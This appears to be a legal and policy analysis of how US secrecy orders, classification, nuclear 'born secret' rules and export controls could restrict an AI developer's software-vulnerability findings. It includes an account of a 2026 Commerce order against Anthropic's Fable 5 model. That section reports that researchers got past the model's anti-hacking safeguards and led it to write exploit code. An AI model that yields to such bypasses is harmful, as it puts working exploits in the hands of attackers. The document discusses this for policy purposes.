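The 2017 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists, but the 2025 figures have weaker sources. The total and the number of John Doe orders come from *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney. The counts of 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals come from *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page that includes some later figures. Adding the new orders to the official 2024 total and subtracting the withdrawals does give 6,543.

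The John Doe column may also be unreliable. In 2024 the Pentagon obtained 102 type 3 orders, which are meant for owners without a security agreement, but the USPTO counted no private inventors. Some of those inventions may have had government funding, or officials may have changed how they count.

Even in 2024, only about one in 1,700 patent applications resulted in a secrecy order, based on the roughly 600,000 applications the USPTO receives each year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Hansen has practiced for more than 25 years without seeing one. But most applications have nothing to do with security, and an application for a new exploit technique would be much more likely to result in an order.

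### How long an order lasts

An order lasts a year, and the Commissioner must renew it whenever the agency that requested it determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. There is no limit on renewals. An order in force during a war lasts until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

President Truman declared an emergency over Korea in December 1950, and because nobody ended it, the emergency rule kept secrecy orders in force without renewal or review until March 1979. The United States has many declared emergencies today, including one over foreign cyber activity, but the USPTO still describes orders as lasting one year at a time, probably because a 1976 law requires a President to name the emergency powers he intends to use. A President who named the emergency rule for secrecy orders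 could try to make them last as long as the cyber emergency.

The owner can petition the USPTO to withdraw an order, change it, or permit disclosure to a particular person. The USPTO sends the petition to the agency that requested the order, so the decision lies with officials who have already decided once in favor of secrecy. After a denial, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Act provides no further appeal to a court. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year to withdraw an order and 20 for permits or changes (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025). These low numbers don't prove that petitions are hopeless, because most orders cover military technology, whose owners may not want to publish.

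A company that loses its appeal could try suing on constitutional grounds, but as of 2007 nobody had successfully challenged a John Doe order in court (Aftergood, *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*). Aftergood called these orders a "constitutional anomaly" because they appear to infringe private speech.

### The 1980 House report

Congress last examined the program closely after the Davida and Nicolai affair. The House Committee on Government Operations found in its 1980 report, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, that Congress had never explained why the country needed invention secrecy in peacetime. The Armed Services Patent Advisory Board, which coordinated the Pentagon's requests, had asked for more than 41,000 orders over 40 years, and no court had ever reviewed whether any order was appropriate.

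The committee thought the system was weighted against private inventors, who could either publish without protection or apply for a patent and risk losing control of the idea. It also criticized the test for issuing an order as subjective, because an agency head's opinion was final and officials had delegated the power to form it to much more junior staff.

Much of what the committee criticized is still law. The main change since then came in 1999, when Congress adapted the secrecy provisions to a new rule requiring the USPTO to publish pending applications.

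### Compensation under section 183

The owner of an invention under a secrecy order can claim compensation for damage the order caused and for any use the government made of the invention. The right to claim begins once the USPTO says that it would have granted the patent without the order. The owner applies to the agency that requested the order. If they can't agree on a settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest.

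The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, fewer than one for every thousand secrecy orders. The department had settled three before litigation and five during it, and had denied ten. Five were still in court, and Congress had dealt with one by a private bill.

The hardest part of claiming compensation is proving the loss. Inventors usually show what an invention is worth by pointing to customers, investors or licensing offers, and a secrecy order prevents the conversations that would produce them. Defense agencies have also argued that an inventor loses nothing if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to use the invention. A company that would sell an exploit technique only to the US government would face the same objection.

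In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims held that lost financing, lost licensing opportunities and blocked demonstrations could support a claim for damage from a secrecy order. After a trial, the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence of damage was too speculative. According to Sierra IP Law's summary of *Hornback v. United States* (1994), an appeals court ruled that section 183 is the only remedy for a secrecy order, so an owner can't avoid the difficulty of proving damage by calling the order a taking.

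Some owners do get paid. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force in May 2014 over secrecy orders on their inventions. The judge rejected their First Amendment claim because the government had already lifted the orders, but let part of the case continue. They settled in December 2015 for $63,000, less than an AI developer would spend on lawyers in a few weeks.

The developer would also have trouble showing any loss. An order restricts disclosure of the method but not its use, so the developer could keep selling scans from its own servers. It would lose the patent right to stop rivals from using the same method, and it would have to estimate the value of that right without having licensed it to anyone.

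### Effects on later research

Two studies have tried to measure the wider effects of secrecy orders. One, Daniel Gross's *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), examined about 11,000 orders from the Second World War, nearly all of which ended with the war. The orders appear to have kept the technology out of public view. But the affected companies shifted their patenting into other fields until at least 1960, and other inventors did less work that built on the secret inventions.

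Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues, in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that never had an order. The secret inventions led to far fewer later inventions, and the gap remained after the government lifted the orders. The study deals mainly with hardware and military technology, so the effect could be quite different in size for software security. A secrecy order on a mitigation would probably still slow later work, because other developers can't improve a defense or build it into their own products if they can't read about it.

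### Applying the Act to the four demands

An agency that wanted the company's findings would get only what the company had put into a patent application. The Act lets defense agencies inspect the application, and its penalties do not apply to officials acting within their authority. The Act does not entitle agencies to the files behind the application, and they can't order a company to apply for a patent.

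The Act was written to impose secrecy, but an order on the scanning method would not normally stop the company from reporting the 400 undisclosed flaws. A report tells the maintainer where the flaw is and how to reproduce it, but not how the model found it. The agency might argue that a batch of reports reveals the method, since readers could work out what kinds of flaws the model looks for. That argument would be weak, because readers could learn as much from the reports of any rival with a similar tool.

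A secrecy order on a mitigation would be more effective. During the 1980 inquiry, the House committee recalled a Navy lawyer's testimony that he could give anyone a barrel of a secret ship paint and they would not soon work out how to make it, but that a patent application for the paint "tells the complete story". Similarly, a company can sometimes ship a mitigation in a closed product, as compiled code that is hard to reverse-engineer. Open-source code would disclose the invention, so the maintainers who most need help would have to go without the mitigation.

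The Act is a clumsy way to keep information from the foreign engineers. The ban on telling new people does not cover engineers who already knew the method when the order was issued, so the 30 foreign engineers could probably keep working on it. The company would have to send their names and addresses to the USPTO and hide the order from them while explaining it to their US citizen colleagues. It would need permission to describe the method to anyone it hired afterwards, foreign or not. If the USPTO issued a type 1 order instead, the company would mainly have to follow export controls, which would apply even without a patent application.

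A secrecy order can only restrict what the company tells people about its invention. The Act doesn't let an agency demand new work, so an agency that wanted the model to search a particular product would have to buy the service or use a rated order. A company worried about secrecy orders can keep its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent. It would then have no patent to use against a rival that developed the same method independently, but most software companies would probably accept that.

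## Classification and the "born secret" doctrine

Under the ordinary classification system, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they cannot classify a private company's independent findings. Nuclear information is the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes it secret no matter who creates it. Some writers on AI policy see that law as a precedent for controlling dangerous AI research.

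### What officials can classify

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the rules for marking information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, confirmed in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that these rules still apply.

An official classifying information for the first time must have the authority to do so and be able to describe the damage to national security that a leak could cause. The information must belong to one of eight categories, and the government must own it, control it, have produced it or have had someone produce it.

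One of the eight categories covers the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, so a flaw in software that runs a power grid or a military network would qualify. The government could also easily describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The company in the invented case therefore depends on the ownership condition for protection. The order also defines "information" as government information, so the same condition applies to its rules on handling secrets. Its sanctions apply to federal employees, contractors, licensees and grantees.

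A President could amend the order and drop the ownership condition. Officials could then classify the company's findings, but they would still need a statute or a contract to stop the company from disclosing them. The Espionage Act punishes people outside government for disclosing national defense information, whether or not it is classified. But courts have generally limited it to information the government has kept closely held, which hardly describes a flaw that a company found for itself in a commercial product.

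### How a private finding can cross the line

The simplest way to classify a company's findings is through a contract. If an agency pays the company to search a product, officials can classify the results from the start because the company produces them for the government. This can affect many products outside the contract. Suppose the company finds a flaw in an open-source compression library while scanning an agency's system, and officials classify it. Thousands of other products use the same library, but the company could not warn the library's maintainers unless it could show that it had found the flaw separately. A dated ledger of hashes like Anthropic's would let the company prove that it held a finding before the contract began.

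The order also requires contractors, licensees and grantees who create something they believe needs classifying to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Selling ordinary office software to a federal department probably doesn't bring everything a company finds under this rule, because the order's definition of information still excludes work the company did for itself.

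A finding can also involve classified information because of what an employee knows. People must sign a nondisclosure agreement before they see classified information, and some engineers at security companies signed one in an earlier job. The agreement binds the engineer, but it could also affect the company. An engineer who learned of a flaw at an intelligence agency and then pointed the company's model at the same code would probably be passing on a secret. If the model found the flaw without the engineer's help, the company would be free to report it, though the engineer could not safely confirm that it was real. A company that hires former intelligence staff would do well to record who chose each target and why.

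The third possibility is that the company uses classified material. Under the order, anyone who restates classified information or puts it in a new form must carry over the original marking, a practice officials call derivative classification. Suppose an agency tells the company in a classified briefing that foreign hackers are getting in through a certain program's login code, and the company uses its model to search that code for flaws. The agency could argue that the finding reveals the contents of the briefing. The company could answer that only the tip was secret and that the flaw is a fact about code anyone may read. The company has the better argument if its report doesn't mention the hackers, but it could avoid the dispute by scanning the program before it accepts the briefing.

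### Whether handing over a copy binds the company's own

If the company gave the agency a copy of all 1,000 records, voluntarily or under one of the powers described earlier, the agency could probably classify its copy. It could do so even if no single record seemed sensitive, because the order lets officials classify a collection that reveals something its separate items do not, such as which hospitals or utilities are easiest to attack.

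The company's own files should stay unclassified. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* defines control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. The company originated these records, and the agency only received them. If receiving a copy gave an agency control, any researcher who sent a bug report to a federal agency could lose the right to discuss the bug, and the ownership condition would mean very little.

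The same flaw could therefore be secret in a government file and public on the maker's website. The order allows for something similar, since classified information is not automatically declassified when identical information leaks. The company should still be careful, because a handover agreement might transfer ownership or promise confidentiality, and if officials explain how they plan to use an exploit, that explanation is classified even though the exploit is not.

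If officials insisted the company's own files were classified, the company would have trouble using the system's internal appeals. Under the order, "authorized holders", meaning people the government has cleared for access, may challenge a classification. The last appeal before the President is to a panel that had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them, according to ISOO, because an agency missed a deadline. Information normally stays classified for ten years, and sometimes up to 25, while a vulnerability may be worth hiding for only a few months. The company would be better off asking a court to declare that the order does not apply to it.

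Ordinary classification would do little for the agency in the invented case. It protects information the government already has, so the agency could not use it to get a copy or order a new search. The company would have to keep quiet only if it signed a contract, which it has not done. If it did sign one, classifying the results would also exclude most of the 30 foreign engineers, since foreign nationals generally cannot get a security clearance.

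### Restricted Data

The nuclear classification system began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and kept the project's strict secrecy, according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (2002). Congress called the protected information Restricted Data.

The current definition of Restricted Data, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition does not mention who owns or created the data. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*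 that information normally starts out open and becomes secret when an official classifies it, whereas Restricted Data is secret from its creation, even if a student works it out alone.

Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States, or give a foreign nation an advantage, faces up to ten years in prison. If the person intends that result, the maximum is life. The Attorney General can also ask a judge to stop a disclosure before it happens, a power that the ordinary classification rules do not provide.

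The Energy Department, which now runs the system, has made it less strict for private inventors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information, and only in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give details. For any new information, officials weigh whether it is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist, and whether publishing it would benefit the public. They must not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need to do so.

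Someone who sketches a new bomb design at home has created Restricted Data under the words of the Act, but the Department of Energy's rules suggest that the design isn't classified until the Secretary signs. A prosecutor would rely on the statute and the defendant on the rules. The defendant's position could weaken. The department's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) would attach expiry dates to many of its regulations, including the nuclear classification rules. The change was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless critical comments led the department to withdraw it, and officials can extend each date by up to five years at a time. If the rules lapsed, the information would still be secret under the statute, but private inventors would lose the protection of requiring the Secretary's decision.

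Restricted Data has no automatic expiry date and stays secret until officials decide that publishing it would not create undue risk. The department reviews its classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose a change. A leak does not end the secrecy, and people with access may not comment on whether a published account is accurate. Under the U.S. Code, officials can also return some information, including information on weapon design, to Restricted Data after moving it to a less protected category.

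### United States v. The Progressive

In one well-known case, the government went to court under the Act to stop a publication. In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. It explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Zhang and Henderson write that Morland had talked to scientists and Energy Department employees and drawn on public information.

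On February 27 the magazine sent the department a copy and asked it to check the technical details. Two officials concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. The department's general counsel called the editors on March 1 to ask them not to publish, and an assistant secretary offered the next day to help them rewrite the secret passages. The magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government got a court order. The government sued on March 8, and a judge issued a temporary order the next day.

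On March 26 Judge Robert Warren turned this into a preliminary injunction, to last until a full trial, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that the Constitution weighs heavily against any prior restraint. But the Supreme Court had suggested in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government could stop publication of troop movements in wartime, and Warren thought the technical details of a hydrogen bomb were comparable.

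The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The judge, relying partly on evidence from the physicist Hans Bethe, found that some of the concepts were not. He also gave weight to the skill needed to recognize the relevant facts and put them together. He did not regard the article as a recipe ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"), but he was concerned that it might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and get the bomb sooner.

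Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. That history was years old, and in his view the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment. The government also had a specific statute in this case, though Warren added that the danger would have justified an injunction without one.

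He was uneasy about the result. Before issuing the injunction, he offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, to decide which passages the magazine should cut, but the parties did not agree.

The magazine later asked the judge to lift the injunction, arguing that the article's three key ideas (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). He refused, and the magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter that set out much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

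No higher court has therefore decided whether the government can stop someone from publishing nuclear information they worked out on their own, or punish them for doing so. Other judges don't have to follow Warren's ruling. The injunction also failed in practice, because it bound only the magazine and its writer while other people were working out the same design.

### SILEX

The Energy Department has also classified private technology without opposition. Australian scientists developed SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, in 1992, according to FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process*. An American company, USEC, later acquired it. In June 2001 the department announced that it had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data, because a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power plants could also help someone make a bomb.

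Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first such use of the Act on privately held information in over twenty years. A department official described the process as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it. They had good reason to cooperate, since a company can't enrich uranium commercially in the United States without government approval.

The case was less unusual than people first thought. In a later correction, the Federation of American Scientists cited officials who remembered at least one similar case involving lasers and another involving fusion work by the private company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the government had told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once a process worked. The head of the department's classification office described a long history of approaching private researchers whose work might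 need review. Most of these cases seem to have ended in agreement, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a company refused.

### Whether any finding is Restricted Data

Very few flaws in widely used commercial or open-source software would meet the Act's definition of Restricted Data. The Energy Department presumes that vulnerabilities of US nuclear weapons to sabotage or unauthorized use are Restricted Data, so a flaw in the code that arms a warhead would qualify. A flaw in an ordinary operating system would not qualify simply because a weapons laboratory uses that system, but it might if the record describing it explained how to use it against a particular weapon. The Act's definition of an atomic weapon excludes a missile or aircraft that carries the device and can be separated from it, so a flaw in guidance software is less likely to qualify.

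Enrichment plants raise a similar problem. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran, got onto computers through flaws in Windows, which ordinary offices and homes also used. The part of the program that changed the centrifuges' speed came much closer to data on producing nuclear material than information about those flaws did. An AI developer that asked its model to write a complete attack on an enrichment plant might therefore create Restricted Data even if the attack exploited only flaws in commercial software.

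Nuclear power plants fall within the literal words of the Act, because they use nuclear material to produce energy. The department's rules nevertheless presume that information on civilian power reactors is unclassified, apart from enrichment technology. Other rules protect the security of nuclear facilities:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts what it calls safeguards information, such as detailed security measures at licensed plants. Its rules bind anyone who acquires that information.
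- The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008) prohibits the unauthorized spread of certain sensitive but unclassified information. Its definitions, as Lexaris reproduces them, include government plutonium production reactors and enrichment equipment.

A record of how to get past the access controls at a named reactor might count as safeguards information. A record of a flaw in a brand of industrial controller that the reactor, breweries and water plants all use probably would not. If a record names a nuclear site, the company should remove it from the file that 200 people can open and get legal advice on it. The nuclear secrecy rules don't cover the rest of the 1,000 records.

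### AI models and the Act

The Act may matter more for a developer's model than for its findings. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources, as Morland did. They also think an open model's weights could be born secret if anyone can retrieve the nuclear information in them. For a closed model, whose developer can filter its output, the secrecy might apply only to the output.

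On intent, they argue that Warren seems to have inferred from the article's potential to cause harm that the magazine had reason to believe it would. A court that followed him might treat a developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models. This reading of one ruling is plausible, but applying it would penalize companies for being candid about danger, and another judge might well reject it.

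As a result, a model's description of a nuclear bomb that almost nobody could build may, oddly, be secret by law, while the same model's working exploit for a hospital network is not. A legislator might therefore want to apply the nuclear rule to vulnerabilities.

### What a "born secret" law for vulnerabilities would have to define

Congress would have to answer several questions that were easier to settle for nuclear weapons.

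| Question | The answer for nuclear information | The difficulty with vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | All data on three subjects | Nearly all software has flaws, so the law would need limits by product, severity or the existence of an exploit |
| When does secrecy begin? | When somebody creates the data | A suspected flaw may turn out to be a false alarm |
| Who may know? | People the government has cleared | The software's maker and maintainers must know, and many live abroad |
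| When does secrecy end? | When officials decide that publication is safe | A public fix can reveal the flaw |
| Who decides? | The Energy Department, sometimes with the Pentagon or intelligence officials | Some agencies want flaws fixed and others want to use them |

Deciding when secrecy begins would immediately cause problems. Outside firms have yet to review more than 31,000 of the suspected flaws that Anthropic's models have found. Under a rule copied from the Atomic Energy Act, Anthropic might have to keep each one secret without knowing whether it was real. If secrecy began only once someone had confirmed a flaw, the company would have a reason to delay checking.

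Congress would also have to decide how much a person must know for a disclosure to be a crime. The nuclear law's "reason to believe" test would work badly, because almost any detailed report of a serious flaw could help some foreign government. A researcher who published 90 days after reporting a flaw to the vendor, as many do now, could be committing a crime. The law would need an explicit defense for people who follow coordinated disclosure.

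### The case for such a law

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes the fullest argument for using the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for AI, though it does not discuss vulnerabilities. Mark and Scher propose that the government could classify sensitive AI research, including private companies' work, to keep it from rogue actors and rival states. They point out that nuclear weapons have been used only twice in war and that there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one. They concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this record. The difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium probably did more.

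A supporter of a born-secret law for software vulnerabilities could point out that private companies now hold many working exploits, and that their own policies largely determine who learns of them. If a company published its exploits carelessly, attackers could use them within hours, and nobody could undo the release. Under existing statutes, an agency has to find the company, show that its records meet a statutory definition and perhaps go to court. A born-secret law would apply at once to every holder under US jurisdiction, including those the government has never heard of.

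The government could also show immediate harm more easily in defending this kind of law than in defending secrecy for AI research. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would require a new statute, and they expect a court to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The harm from a paper on training methods is usually distant and uncertain, whereas a working exploit for the software in thousands of insulin pumps could kill people the same week it was published.

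### The case against it

A "born secret" law for software vulnerabilities would mostly burden the people it was meant to protect. Keeping bomb designs secret deprives the public of very little, and Warren could see no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. But secrecy about a software flaw would leave users exposed, because the software's maker can fix the flaw only if somebody is allowed to explain it.

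Exempting reports to software makers would solve part of this. But open-source maintainers publish their fixes, and anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. Maintainers would therefore break the law by fixing a flaw unless the secrecy ended as soon as the fix appeared.

Secrecy also does less good if other people find the same flaw. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 exploits for previously unknown flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They found that other people discovered and made public about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year, and that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

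The same year, in a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined records of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software such as the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. They estimated that two or more people independently reported the same flaw within a year in 15 to 20 percent of cases. For Android alone, the figure was 13.9 percent within 60 days.

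The two estimates differ partly because RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen and kept quiet, while the Harvard paper covered popular products that many researchers were searching for flaws to earn rewards. Neither estimate could include flaws that a foreign intelligence service had found and kept to itself, so both probably understate how many flaws somebody else knows. At RAND's rate, other people would publicly disclose about 23 of the company's 400 unreported flaws in a year, compared with 60 to 80 at the Harvard rate.

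Both estimates predate AI systems that can search large amounts of code, and the evidence since then is much rougher. Duplicates make up about 23 percent of the entries in Anthropic's ledger and about 11 percent of the scanner findings that professional testers checked. These figures show that separate searches often find the same flaws, but they are not rediscovery rates in the RAND or Harvard sense, since a duplicate may match a flaw that was already public or one that the same company's model had found before.

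How long a flaw stays secret also depends on how many others are searching for it. If each rival developer independently has a one-in-ten chance of finding any given flaw in a year, one rival would find about 40 of the 400, and five would together find about 164. The real figure could be higher, because similar models are likely to notice similar mistakes, or lower for flaws in obscure products that nobody else is searching. A flaw in a library like OpenSSL, which several AI developers already search, is unlikely to stay secret for as long as the RAND average suggests.

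A US law would also not bind foreign companies or criminals who search the same code. Physical limits helped the nuclear rules work. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and that building one took a large industry. But almost anyone with a computer can run an exploit, which is a good reason to be careful with exploits but also means that keeping American companies quiet would protect the public less. Zhang and Henderson have a similar doubt even about nuclear secrets. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct those secrets, governments should perhaps rely less on restricting information and more on stopping its harmful use.

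Companies might also search less for vulnerabilities, much as companies under secrecy orders in the Second World War moved their patenting into other fields. An AI developer that faced prison for mishandling its findings might stop scanning other people's software for free, and the maintainers who now receive its reports would have to find the flaws themselves.

A much narrower version would have the best chance of working. It would cover working exploits for a published list of critical systems, let the holder tell the maker and the federal civilian cyber agency at any time, and end when a fix was available or after a fixed number of days. That would amount to coordinated disclosure with criminal penalties for publishing an exploit early. Careful companies already follow similar rules voluntarily, so it would mainly affect careless ones. It would not help an agency that wanted to keep the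 400 flaws unfixed, because the company could report them all to the people who could fix them.

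## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

Export controls are the government's most direct way to keep a company's findings from foreign nationals. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, effective immediately. It imposed one on Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it shut off its two newest models for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

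### What the Commerce Department controls

Most of this power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike the Defense Production Act, has no expiry date. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President must control exports of items under US jurisdiction and their later movement between or within foreign countries. He must also control some of the work Americans do for foreign military, security or intelligence services, wherever they do it. A US company building exploits for a foreign spy agency might therefore need permission even if it sent no files abroad.

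The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover nearly everything that originates in the United States, but only a small part of it appears on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code, such as 4E001, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Whether an exporter needs a license for a listed item depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Unlisted items usually need no license, but Commerce can still require one if it is worried about a particular user or use.

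The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also review license applications. Congress has recommended that decisions generally take no more than 30 days, which is slow for a flaw that attackers are already using. The penalties are much heavier than those under the Defense Production Act. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and Commerce can impose civil penalties even for an honest mistake.

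Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rule treats it as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India reads controlled technology in a San Francisco office, for example, the law treats that as an export to India. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program. *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* defines a release as an inspection that reveals the technology to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it.

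BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* excludes published technology, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for instance from a public website or a library. Commerce has narrowed this exclusion before. Since 2020 it has controlled some computer files for 3D-printing guns, even after someone posts them online.

### Letters to one company, and the limits on court review

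Commerce normally changes its controls by publishing a regulation. The Act also lets it send an individual company an is-informed letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a license for a given export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The government does not publish the letters, and public rules often follow them.

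A company has fewer legal arguments than usual against such a letter. Businesses normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public before making most rules and lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from both provisions.

The company can still argue that the letter violates the Constitution or that Commerce went beyond the powers Congress gave it. The second argument is hard to win because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. A company facing a civil penalty gets a formal hearing, but it would have to defy the letter first.

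### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement was that Anthropic obtain a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented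 one of Anthropic's customers, writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, iTnews), but he gave no evidence for it in the letter. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports David Sacks's account that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability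 of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, and that the bypass exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It warned that recalling models over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

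Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result, but others can easily check the claim. If a Chinese model can write the same demonstration, keeping Fable from Chinese users would not deny them that ability. The Act requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign products make a control ineffective.

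The government's better argument is that a bypass might unlock other, more dangerous abilities. Fable ran on the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. One narrow bypass does not show that a broad one exists, and Anthropic set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests too, so that a small bypass would reach only low-risk tasks. But Anthropic also expected someone to find a broad bypass eventually, so an official could reasonably have worried about one.

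### How the order ended

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process the Act requires, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted answers by June 26.

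That day Lutnick partly lifted the order. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense only because Anthropic knew exactly who would be using it.

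Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

According to Spencer Fane's article, Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for deciding whether either had happened and no procedure for an appeal.

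In July the head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, because is-informed letters do not follow the same procedure as licenses, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary release framework that President Trump had ordered in June. In August a group of senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a clear public framework, according to the Office of Sen. Warner (2026).

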